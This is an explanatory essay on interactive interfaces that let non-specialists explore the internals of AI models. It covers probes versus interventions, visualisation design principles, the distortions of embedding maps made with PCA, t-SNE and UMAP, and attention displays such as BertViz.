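# Interactive interfaces that let non-specialists explore the inside of AI models

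## What an interface has to carry from the model to the reader

Interpretability research measures what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers mostly share the results with each other, as plots, tables and code. Over the past decade, several groups have also built interactive displays of these measurements. These are web pages where a person can type a sentence, select a part of the model and see what it did, without writing a program. Such displays could help non-specialists, meaning people without training in machine-learning research. This group includes members of the public, doctors or teachers who work with a model, and many auditors, who must reach a defensible finding about a model that somebody else built. Whether the displays do help them depends on how much of the model's computation the displays preserve and how people interpret what they see.

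### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word or a syllable. Suppose someone gives it a singer's name followed by "was born in 19". The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar tokens. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and rewrites every list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last token's list after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, which in this example is the digit of the decade.

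An activation may have no single number that represents a person's year of birth, so researchers look for a direction, a line through the space of activations along which some property increases. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, with (2, 5, 1) for a singer born in 1917 and (6, 5, 0) for an actor born in 1984. If people born later tend to have a higher first number and a lower third one, then subtracting the third from the first gives a score that rises with the year, from 1 for the singer to 6 for the actor. This subtraction is a very simple probe, a small classifier or formula that researchers fit to read a property from activations. Its weights (1, 0, −1) give the direction.

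Reading the score is an observation and doesn't change the model. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activation to see whether the output changes. Here, the researcher would push the singer's activation along the direction until its score is 6, which gives (4.5, 5, −1.5), and then run the remaining layers. If the model now gives a birth year in the 1980s, it uses that direction for birth years. If it still answers 1917, the probe has found something that the model contains but does not use in this way.

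### Why a good reading can mislead

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers use the same directions for reading a model and for steering it, but a direction that reads a model well can still fail to steer it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes to read real birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations for 8,000 names. They then replaced one person's score with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to match. With no intervention, the mean squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, or roughly 3.7 decades. Steering with the ordinary probe left the error at 13.7, even though that probe had read birth years more accurately than any other method. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights read birth years less well but steered much better, with an error of 7.1. A direction found by optimising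 the intervention itself reached 6.4, which still leaves the model about two and a half decades off.

The cause is in the arithmetic of fitting. Along each of the main axes on which activations vary, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance along the axis + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Where activations hardly vary, a tiny chance covariance gets divided by almost nothing, and the weight explodes. The probe then leans on faint patterns that the model ignores. Emneby and colleagues scored the probes on the same people they had fitted them to, which flatters the ordinary probe's reading. The failure does not depend on that, though. In a toy network for which they could list every possible input, the best-reading probe pointed almost at a right angle to the directions that governed the output.

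Safety-related properties show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model is under instructions to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large catalogue. Researchers treat each feature as a single unit of meaning. The team ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.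 Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones did. A truth gauge built on this probe could therefore show a large change when the model's answer had not changed.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found that changing some activations in the middle layers affected the count, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from some activations, but changing those activations had no effect. An interface that shows only what probes read well would leave out the middle-layer activations and make the final-layer ones seem more important than they are.

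### Who reads, and what they ask

The best-known classification of this field's audiences is in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018). It divides them into three overlapping groups: model developers, model users with some technical background, and non-experts. It has no separate category for auditors. Most of the work for non-experts that the survey describes taught them what a neural network is, while the tools for looking inside working models mostly served the people who built or deployed them.

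That division matters because each group asks different questions. A member of the public usually wants to know whether they can rely on one particular answer and why the model treated them that way. A radiologist wants to know whether an image model responds to the lesion or to the hospital's label in the corner of the scan, and has knowledge of the subject that the developers may lack. An auditor asks about many cases at once, such as whether a model that ranks job applications takes account of the applicant's age, for which jobs, and whether a second auditor could repeat the check and get the same result. A display that gives a vivid account of a single case can serve a member of the public well and still be nearly useless to an auditor.

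### Measuring, drawing, reading, deciding

Four steps separate the model from anyone's judgement of it. The audit of the job-ranking model shows how each step can go wrong independently of the others.

| Step | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Researchers compute something from the model, such as a probe's score | The probe reads applicants' age along a direction that has no effect on the ranking |
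| Drawing | Software turns the numbers into a picture | Flattening thousands of dimensions to two puts older and younger applicants on top of each other, though the model keeps them apart |
| Reading | A person forms a belief about the model from the picture | The auditor takes the distance between two dots for a difference in rank |
| Deciding | The person acts on the belief | The auditor clears the model for every job after looking at applications for one |

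A display is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. This depends on how the measurements are made and drawn, not on whether people find the display convincing. Interventions can show that a measurement is faithful, and user studies can show that people read the picture correctly, but high user ratings are not evidence of either. Emneby and colleagues' ordinary probe would make a very convincing display, since anyone could type in a famous name and see the right year.

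### Lessons from visual analytics

Designers of interactive graphics have worked for decades on how to draw data and how people read it, mostly with data other than model internals. Their most quoted rule, from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996), is "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The reader sees the whole collection, zooms in on a part, hides what is irrelevant and clicks on an item for details. Shneiderman had rediscovered the rule in ten projects, but called it only a starting point. He added three tasks: relating items to each other, keeping a history of the user's actions, and extracting a selection for use elsewhere. Of these, auditors most need the history, because someone else has to be able to retrace their steps, but Shneiderman noted that most prototypes of the time lacked it.

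The rule's standing comes more from use than from testing. In *Beyond Guidelines*, Craft and Cairns reviewed at least 52 works that cited it. Thirty-four described new systems, and many of those used the rule as a justification without explaining how it had shaped the design. Craft and Cairns found no obvious study that had validated it. The rule is a sensible habit of experienced designers, but following it doesn't guarantee that an interface will be understandable.

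Large data also break the first step of Shneiderman's rule. A decade after he proposed it, Keim, Mansmann and colleagues pointed out in *Challenges in Visual Data Analysis* that data often exceed the pixels on a screen by several orders of magnitude. Their revised rule begins with "Analyse First - Show the Important", followed by zooming, filtering, further analysis and details. Llama-2-7B, a small language model by today's standards, produces 32 activations of 4,096 numbers each for every token, or 131,072 in total. A document of 500 tokens yields about 65 million numbers, some thirty times the number of pixels on an ordinary high-definition screen, so an interface has to leave most of them out before the reader sees anything.

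*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive essay from Google, shows how many choices go into what a visitor sees. Its overview displays 16,384 features of a Gemma model as coloured dots, and visitors can hover over a dot to see its label or search for a topic. A sparse autoencoder has already determined what counts as a feature, and a language model has written each label based on texts that activate the feature. An algorithm called UMAP has positioned the dots, a clustering procedure has coloured them, and a language model has named the clusters. Hussein and colleagues observe that many of the features concern programming, which probably reflects the training data. If a search for a topic finds nothing, the topic is missing from the labels, but the model may well still represent it.

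Keim and colleagues also concluded that when a calculation can settle a well-defined question, the analyst should use it instead of a picture. Designers of AI interfaces could take this more seriously. If the auditor only wants to know whether changing the age on an application changes its rank, the auditor can change the age on a few thousand applications and count how many change rank. Exploring helps when the question is still vague, for instance when nobody knows which properties of an applicant to vary.

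Many tools try to make selection easier with linked views, in which picking an item in one panel highlights it in the others. Heer and Shneiderman's *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis* treats such controls as half of the design of any visualisation, alongside the display of the data. Hohman and colleagues found many deep-learning tools with multiple linked views and judged that so much information at once can overwhelm people. They also reported that most work from the AI side of the field included no user study, so designers often had little way of knowing where their readers got lost.

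The kind of study a designer needs depends on what might be wrong with the design. Munzner's *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* separates four levels at which a design can fail. The designer may pick a problem that the users do not have, show them the wrong kind of data for it, choose a picture or control that does not get the data across, or write software that runs too slowly. Designers can check the choice of problem by interviewing and observing users. They can check the choice of data only by having people use the tool for their own work. They can check the picture or control with a laboratory experiment that measures time and errors on set tasks, and the software by measuring how fast it runs. The levels are nested in this order, so a mistake at one level affects all the later ones, however well the designer handles those.

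In Munzner's example of the wrong data, designers drew maps of the links between web pages to help people who felt lost while browsing. Nobody needs a mental model of that network to find a page, so the maps added to the work they were meant to reduce. A diagram of a model's layers could easily do the same to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, and a laboratory study in which participants trace paths through the diagram quickly and correctly would never reveal the mistake. The nested model also has a gap when applied to neural networks, because none of its four threats is that the data fail to measure what the designer thinks they measure. That threat is always present with probes and sparse autoencoders, and no amount of work with users will remove it.

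### Where the idea came from

The ambition to let readers do more than look goes back to *Explorable Explanations* (Victor, 2011), an essay in which the interface designer Bret Victor wanted text to become "an environment to think in". In one example, an analysis of a California ballot proposal to charge car owners $18 a year for state parks, readers can drag the fee up or down and watch the parks' budget change in the next sentence. In another, they can adjust a digital audio filter and watch six linked pictures of its behaviour change. By doing this, they can discover that a formula the textbook presents as exact is an approximation that works well only in some settings.

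The point was to let readers catch the author's mistakes. In *transactional interpretations*, an email written five years later, Victor (2016) proposed two questions for anyone who builds such a thing: can a reader learn something from the model that its author does not already know, and could a reader use it to argue against the author? Victor wrote that a reader who can do neither is passive, however much they click. In a 2024 postscript to the original essay, he complained that the term had come to cover any article with interactive pictures, and that almost all of these only teach. The complaint matters to auditors because a tool that can only confirm what the developer says about a model is of little use in checking it.

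TensorFlow Playground brought direct manipulation to neural networks. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes a small network that trains in the browser while the user changes its layers, units, learning rate or data, without writing code. Because the network has only two basic inputs, each unit's response to every possible input fits into one small square picture, and the whole network fits on the screen. Nothing has to be left out, which makes the Playground about as faithful as a display can be. It also passes Victor's first test, since people on Reddit competed to find settings that could separate two interleaved spirals. There is little evidence that it teaches anything, though. The paper reports enthusiastic comments and onlookers who gasped as the network failed, but no controlled study. Later lessons such as Transformer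 Explainer and PatchLens apply the hands-on approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but they can't show everything in the network.

Two publishers tried to make such work routine. The journal *Distill* opened in March 2017 with the aim of letting readers work directly with machine-learning models (Nielsen, 2017). It stopped four years later. Its volunteer editors had sometimes spent more than 50 hours on a single article, and Distill (2021) said the main obstacle was the effort that interactive articles take and the rare mix of scientific and design skill they require. Google's PAIR group has kept going with its Explorables. Google's *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations* describes the first ones, which dealt with fairness. One lets readers tune a model that diagnoses a disease, and another shows that hiding students' gender from a model that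 predicts grades does not always remove the model's bias and can make it worse. Google PAIR's *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained* now lists Explorables on topics from privacy to sparse autoencoders. Hussein and colleagues' essay is part of the series and shows both sides of Victor's distinction on one page. Buttons play through steering examples that the authors picked, and a live demonstration from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lets visitors choose their own.

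*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) proposes giving lay readers an even more active part. It argues that explanations tend to close a question, because the system explains and the user accepts, and that people come to understand a thing by handling it. The design draws on the margins of medieval manuscripts, where readers wrote comments and objections. A reader would pick a token, follow its position through the 12 layers of GPT-2, an old model, and annotate the places where its meaning seems to shift. Over time, the paths and notes of many readers could form a commentary on the model. The project is still at the design stage, and workshops for scientists, teachers and artists are yet to come, so there are no results on whether people learn anything true this way.

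Benabdallah also holds that every display is an interpretation and that no single picture of a model's layers is the correct one. She is right about pictures, and her plan to offer many styles side by side is a good response, since readers can see what changes with the style and what stays the same. Some readings are still better than others. Flattening a map partly determines the shape of a token's path across it, but following that path is still an observation. Benabdallah also wants readers to be able to manipulate the model's representations. If the finished interface lets them change an activation and watch the output, they will be able to check claims that earlier readers left as notes in the margin.

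## Maps of embeddings and the distances they distort

An embedding map is a scatterplot in which each dot stands for a word, a text, an image or an activation, and similar items tend to lie near each other. Suppose an auditor feeds 10,000 job applications to a ranking model and saves one activation of 4,096 numbers for each. The map replaces each activation with two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position, so the auditor can see the whole collection at once. The usual methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Each loses different information, so the distance between two dots can be informative under one method and meaningless under another.

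### Four points that do not fit on a page

A flat map cannot accurately show four applications whose activations all lie at distance 1 from each other. Three of them fit on a page as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the fourth belongs above the page, at the tip of a pyramid. If the map places the four dots at the corners of a square with side 1, each diagonal is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so two of the six pairs look 41 per cent further apart than the rest. If it puts the fourth dot in the middle of the triangle, that dot is only 0.58 from the others and looks like a typical case with three unusual ones around it. No flat arrangement has a lower ratio of longest to shortest distance than the square.

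A space with more dimensions can hold more points that are all equally far apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that ten dimensions can hold 11 such points. By the same rule, the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Llama-2-7B could hold 4,097.

Flattening also distorts distances in real data. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, searched measurements of gene activity in cells from mouse embryos and found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight equidistant cells. Some groups were tight and others widely spread, but both kinds looked equally scattered on a UMAP map. In two datasets, flattening increased the ratio of the longest to the shortest distance within such groups by a factor of 4 to 200. Chari and Pachter also calculated that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20 per cent of their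 true values would take 1,842 dimensions. That figure comes from a theorem that covers every possible dataset, so a particular dataset may need fewer dimensions, but two will rarely be enough.

### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average activation from every item. It then finds the direction along which the items vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. An item's scores on the first two directions are its coordinates on the map. If the dataset contained only the singer at (2, 5, 1) and the actor at (6, 5, 0) from the earlier example, the first axis would run mostly along the first number, and the second number would have no effect because it is the same for both.

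A PCA map projects points straight onto a flat surface, like a shadow on a wall, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. Dots that lie far apart on the map are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but dots that touch may still be far apart in a direction the map has dropped. Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017) illustrate this in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* with a flattened globe on which Washington appears right next to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar.

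The directions of greatest variance may also have little to do with the reader's question. Job applications probably differ most in length and occupation, and the applicant's age might show up only on the seventh axis. The four equidistant applications vary equally in every direction, so the choice of directions is arbitrary. The map could be a square or a triangle with a dot in the middle, since both are shadows of the pyramid. With most data, however, PCA gives the same map every time. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) explains that its tool for comparing two sets of embeddings uses PCA by default because PCA is repeatable in this way and does not distort the large-scale layout.

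### t-SNE

t-SNE gives up on distances in general and tries to keep neighbours together. It begins in the full space by converting distances into shares. For each item i, it centres a bell curve on the item's activation xᵢ and gives every other item j the share

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two activations and σᵢ is the width of the curve. The shares around each item add up to 1, and near items get most of the total. Van der Maaten and Hinton read each share as the probability that j would be i's neighbour.

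The user does not set the widths directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each item, and the software searches for the σᵢ that produces it:

perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

If 30 items had equal shares and the rest had none, H would be log₂ 30 and the perplexity would be 30. Typical perplexity settings are between 5 and 50. Because every item gets the same effective number of neighbours, the curve is narrow where items are crowded and wide where they are sparse. This step loses the information about how tightly a group is packed.

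The software then averages the two shares of each pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of items. This ensures that even an item far from all the others influences the map. Next, it scatters the dots at random near the centre of the page and computes how similar each pair looks there, using the dots' positions yᵢ:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ ÷ Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

This formula uses a Student t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. With a bell curve of exp(−d²), two items at distance 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, which the t-curve reaches at a distance of 0.53 on the page. Two items at distance 2 have a similarity of 0.018, which the t-curve reaches only at 7.3. So close neighbours stay about where they were, and moderately distant items move much further away. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this curve because a page has too little room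 for all the moderately distant items, which otherwise crowd into the middle and fill the spaces between groups. The white gaps in a t-SNE map come partly from this choice.

Finally, the software moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Each pair of dots acts like a spring that pulls them together when they are too far apart and pushes them apart when they are too close. The penalty is large for separating two true neighbours, with a large p and a small q, but small for placing two unrelated items side by side. The map also depends on the random start, so two runs on the same data can give different results.

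### UMAP

UMAP has the same aim but builds a network first. As *UMAP* (2018) describes it, the software finds the k nearest neighbours of each item and gives each link the weight

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ),

where d is the distance to the neighbour, ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour of all, and σ is chosen so that an item's weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always has d = ρ and therefore weight 1, whether it lies at distance 0.1 or 10. An application that resembles no other is thus tied to its nearest neighbour as firmly as one in the middle of a crowd.

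If a link has a different weight from each of its two items, UMAP combines the weights, a and b, into a + b − ab. It then lays out the network on the page by pulling linked dots together and pushing each dot away from a random sample of the others. Sampling avoids the sum over all pairs that t-SNE needs, which makes UMAP efficient on large collections. UMAP also usually starts from a layout calculated from the network, so its results tend to vary less between runs. The min-dist setting controls how tightly the dots can pack, and the UMAP paper calls it "an essentially aesthetic parameter". The number of neighbours, k, matters more. When the developers mapped colours drawn at random from a cube, small values of k produced structure that was only sampling noise.

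### Which readings survive

The simplest way to find out what a map preserves is to map data whose shape is already known. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) did this in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an interactive article in *Distill*. In one test, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but the two came out about the same size on the map. In another test, with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another pair. A perplexity of 50 showed this correctly when each cluster had 50 points, but none of the settings they tried did when each had 200. They also mapped 500 random points in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map showed dramatic clusters that were not in the data.

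Earlier mathematical work had shown that if the data contain clear clusters, t-SNE will show them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*, showed that the converse fails. Clusters on the map do not imply clusters in the data, and a map without clusters does not rule them out. Readers have only the map, so they would need the converse to infer that the data are clustered.

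The fiercest argument about these maps took place in biology, where researchers use them to display cell types. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap, was consistently above 0.7, equivalent to sharing fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours. To show how little the maps preserved, they built a program that forces any dataset into a chosen shape, such as an elephant. By two measures, the elephant map preserved the distances between cell types and the variation within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

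Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They found that a cell's neighbours on the map were of the same type as the cell more than 90 per cent of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. Because the cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, they repeated the test on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion. However, every map preserved fewer than 40 per cent of the exact nearest neighbours.

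If a map of job applications behaves like the cell maps, a dot surrounded by nurses very probably belongs to a nurse, but the application beside it is probably not the most similar one in the collection. An auditor who needs two near-identical applicants of different ages should therefore not choose them by their closeness on the map. Lause and colleagues also found that t-SNE and UMAP separated the cell types much more cleanly than the full data did. They took this as a sign that distances in the full space are a poor guide to cell type. That may be true, but it also means that the map makes groups look more distinct than they are in the model's own embeddings.

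The reply did not address another of Chari and Pachter's findings, which is even more relevant to audits. They checked whether cells from embryos grown inside and outside the womb were mixed together. With one way of preparing the data, cells that were well mixed in the full space looked more separate on the map, while with another, some populations that were completely separate in the full space looked well mixed. An auditor using such a map to check whether a model separates older and younger applicants could make either mistake.

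| What the reader sees | On a PCA map | On a t-SNE or UMAP map |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots close together | The items may be far apart in a direction the map dropped | The items are often of the same kind, but may not be each other's nearest neighbours |
| Two dots far apart | The items are at least that far apart | The items may be neighbours that the map has separated |
| A wide cluster | Its members vary at least that much | The width is not a measure of how much they vary |
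| A gap between clusters | The groups differ along one of the main axes | The groups may differ, but the size of the gap means little and noise can produce one |
| A dot at the far left | The item has an extreme score on the first axis | The position has no meaning of its own |

Both sides in the biology dispute agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should base calculations on them, but they disagree about using them for exploration. Chari and Pachter consider the maps counterproductive for this purpose, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses that the researcher then checks in the full data. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, similarly calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration that easily misleads people who do not understand how it works. Lause and colleagues' recommendation is reasonable as long as researchers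 check their hypotheses, and an interface can make that step easy or leave it out.

### What interaction repairs

The best-known interactive map is Google's Embedding Projector, a web page that accepts any table of embeddings. Before building it, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers at the company, who wanted to inspect an item's neighbours, see the overall layout and find meaningful directions (*Embedding Projector*, 2016). In one of the paper's examples, an engineer wants to check that a music recommender places "Whole Lotta Love" near "Stairway to Heaven", and not "Let It Go". The Projector draws PCA and t-SNE maps in two or three dimensions. Users can search for an item, colour the dots by a property, zoom, rotate, and make a new map of a selection. The paper reports no user tests.

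Of these functions, the list of neighbours is the most useful for correcting the map's distortions. Clicking on a dot lists its nearest neighbours with their distances and highlights them on the map. The list is computed from the embeddings, not the drawing, so it includes near neighbours that the map places on the other side of the page. The reader can see that the map shows such a distance wrongly and find the correct one in the list.

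Custom axes address another misreading by giving a dot's position a definite meaning, which it never has on a t-SNE map. The user types two search terms, and the Projector averages the embeddings that match each term and uses the difference between the averages as an axis. An auditor could put applications that mention a recent degree at one end and those that mention thirty years' experience at the other. The axis still shows only that a property can be read from the embeddings, and as Emneby and colleagues' probes showed, the model may not use that property.

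Rotating a three-dimensional view helps less than it seems to. The four equidistant applications fit perfectly in three dimensions, but a fifth at the same distance from all the others would not. Even so, users of ELIA, an interface for exploring language models, liked its 3D PCA plot. Running t-SNE again on selected items gives them more room, but the new map has the same faults as the old one.

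Wattenberg and colleagues recommend viewing a t-SNE map at several perplexity settings, since a cluster that appears at only one of them is suspect. But the perplexity slider also lets people search for the picture they hoped to see. The Projector can store a map's coordinates in a small file, so a second auditor can open the identical map. The first auditor would also have to record the settings they rejected to reveal such a search.

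Differences between runs are a useful warning, but agreement between them doesn't show that a pattern is real. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on a knotted loop at a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places. But *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that some maps are extremely stable even though they fit noise. Its example of a misleading public map is a UMAP map from a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The map coloured people by self-reported race and seemed to show well-defined clusters. These were an artefact of UMAP, and the map didn't include a warning about this.

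Many later tools make the maps larger and faster without making them easier to read correctly. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) describes a tool that can draw millions of dots and link them to other data. In its demonstration, a user filters 196,630 wine reviews by country and score, then clicks on an outlying dot to read the review. Reading the original text is a good way to check whether two items are alike, but filtering doesn't correct any distortion, because the remaining dots stay where they were. The evaluation compares the tool's features with those of its competitors and measures its drawing speed, but does not test how accurately people interpret the maps. Emblaze, one of several tools listed in *WizMap* (2023), traces how dots move between the maps of two sets of embeddings, but a dot's movement could come from the flattening as easily as from a change in the model.

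Chari and Pachter used a UMAP map of cells to place points they had spread evenly at random, and the points took on a shape like that of the cells. Letting visitors type their own sentence and see it land on a map therefore calls for caution, because the sentence would always land somewhere plausible, even if it resembled nothing in the collection.

### Marking the distortion

A more direct remedy is to show readers where the map is wrong. Heulot and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with 24 data analysts and 1,536 trials. Half the trials used a plain map. In the other half, moving the mouse over a dot coloured the rest of the map by true distance from that item, from white (close) to black (far). The analysts judged whether a highlighted dot was an outlier, whether it had the wrong label, whether two sets of dots belonged to the same cluster, and how many clusters there were.

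The colouring raised accuracy by 35 percentage points when analysts judged whether two sets belonged together, and by 74 points on the difficult items, most of which they got wrong with the plain map. It also raised accuracy by about 16 points on questions about outliers and wrong labels. It did not help analysts count clusters, because the colours show distances from only one item at a time and they had to remember the rest. They took about twice as long with the colours, and three times as long when counting. Everyone saw the plain map first, so practice may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to account for a rise of 74 points.

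The analysts were no more confident with the colours than without them, and their confidence had little to do with whether they were right. An interface therefore can't rely on readers to notice when they need the colours, and should probably show the colours by default whenever someone asks about a particular dot.

Researchers are still working on ways to measure distortion. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that displays distortion on biologists' maps. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) proposes an index for the gaps between dots, which is useful because colouring the dots cannot show distortion in empty areas.

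### How accurately people read the maps

*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the largest controlled comparison. Sixty participants, nearly all graduate students and most of them in computer science, looked at grey dots on maps that 12 methods had made of eight datasets. They circled the clusters they saw, the cluster that contained a marked dot, the cluster nearest to a marked cluster, and the densest cluster. The researchers compared each selection with the true groups in the full data to calculate precision, the share of selected dots that belonged to the right group.

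| Task | Average precision, 12 methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | 69% | UMAP, 89% |
| Find the cluster a dot belongs to | 67% | UMAP, 86% |
| Find the nearest cluster | 32% | UMAP, 44% |
| Find the densest cluster | 29% | t-SNLE, a linear relative of t-SNE, 41% |

People could see which dots belonged together, but even with the best method they were mostly wrong about distance and density. They also had help that someone exploring an unfamiliar model does not have. Xia and colleagues picked datasets whose groups were visible on at least one map, and 20 other students had chosen the settings for each method after being told how many groups there were and how large they were.

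The participants also ranked the maps by how well they separated the clusters, placing UMAP first and NMF, a linear method, last. Yet when they had to find the nearest cluster, NMF had the second-highest precision, almost level with UMAP, and the highest recall, so people captured more of the right cluster with it than with any other method. Designers who choose a map because users like it will tend to choose one with clear gaps between clusters, whatever question the reader is trying to answer.

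Neither this study nor Heulot and colleagues' tested members of the public. In an earlier experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, experts judged the quality of maps fairly consistently, while novices disagreed widely. Members of the public would therefore probably be less accurate than the computer science students.

### What analysts do with them

Professionals have not followed the warnings. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used such maps. Seventy-five used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Of all 136, 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method. Most papers that looked for neighbours, outliers or clusters used a method that preserved what the task required, but papers that compared distances or densities did so much less often. The team found the same pattern when they excluded papers published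 before the best-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP.

Their conclusion about distances is less well supported than their conclusion about habits. They cite Xia and colleagues as showing that PCA helps people compare the distances between clusters more accurately, but Xia and colleagues rejected that hypothesis. UMAP had significantly higher precision than PCA on the task (44 against 39 per cent), though PCA had higher recall. PCA preserves large distances better, but its clusters overlap more, which may make them hard to tell apart.

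Interviews with 12 practitioners help explain the misuse. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasant to look at, with well-separated groups. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise anything else. Two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. One participant said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Jeon and colleagues separately interviewed eight experts, and five of them also blamed the software, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished packages while the alternatives are hard for practitioners to find and run.

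*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. But they use the resulting maps both to find hypotheses and to confirm them, which can lead to circular reasoning. For example, if an auditor notices on a map that older applicants form a cluster, presenting the same map as proof does not test that observation.

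Jeon and colleagues suggest that software could recommend a method for the user's task, warn about unsuitable settings and mark badly placed dots. They worry that full automation would leave people unable to judge a poor map. This matters for researchers, who will make many maps, but less for a member of the public who opens one page once. If warnings have not changed the habits of people who publish on visualisation, a caption under a public map is unlikely to do better. An interface for non-specialists could instead ask what the user wants to know before showing anything. It could then show a map with true neighbours highlighted if the question is which items belong together, or give a number if the question is how far apart two groups are.

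## Attention lines and heat maps over the input

Embedding maps compare many texts at once, but interfaces that explain a single answer more often show the input text itself, with lines between the words or shading over them. The lines usually stand for attention weights, and the shading for an estimate of how much each word influenced the output. These are different measures, and either can mislead users about which words mattered.

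### What the lines stand for

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head turns every token's activation into three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head multiplies its query qᵢ entry by entry with the key kⱼ of each token j, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries. It then converts these scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

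αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d).

If two tokens have scores of 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Finally, the head multiplies each token's value vⱼ by its weight and adds up the results:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Most attention displays show the weights but not the value vectors. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, which prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it takes information from. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and colours distinguish the heads. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one input produces 384 attention patterns. A second view shows them all as thumbnails, and a third shows which entries of the query and key vectors produce a weight. Vig wrote that the tool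 should also show the value vectors in future.

In one of Vig's examples, GPT-2 is given "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by "She" or "He". One attention head links "She" strongly to "nurse", and "He" more to "doctor". Vig suggests that this head may be a source of gender bias. This is a good hypothesis, but Vig did not test it by changing the head and checking whether GPT-2 continued the sentence differently.

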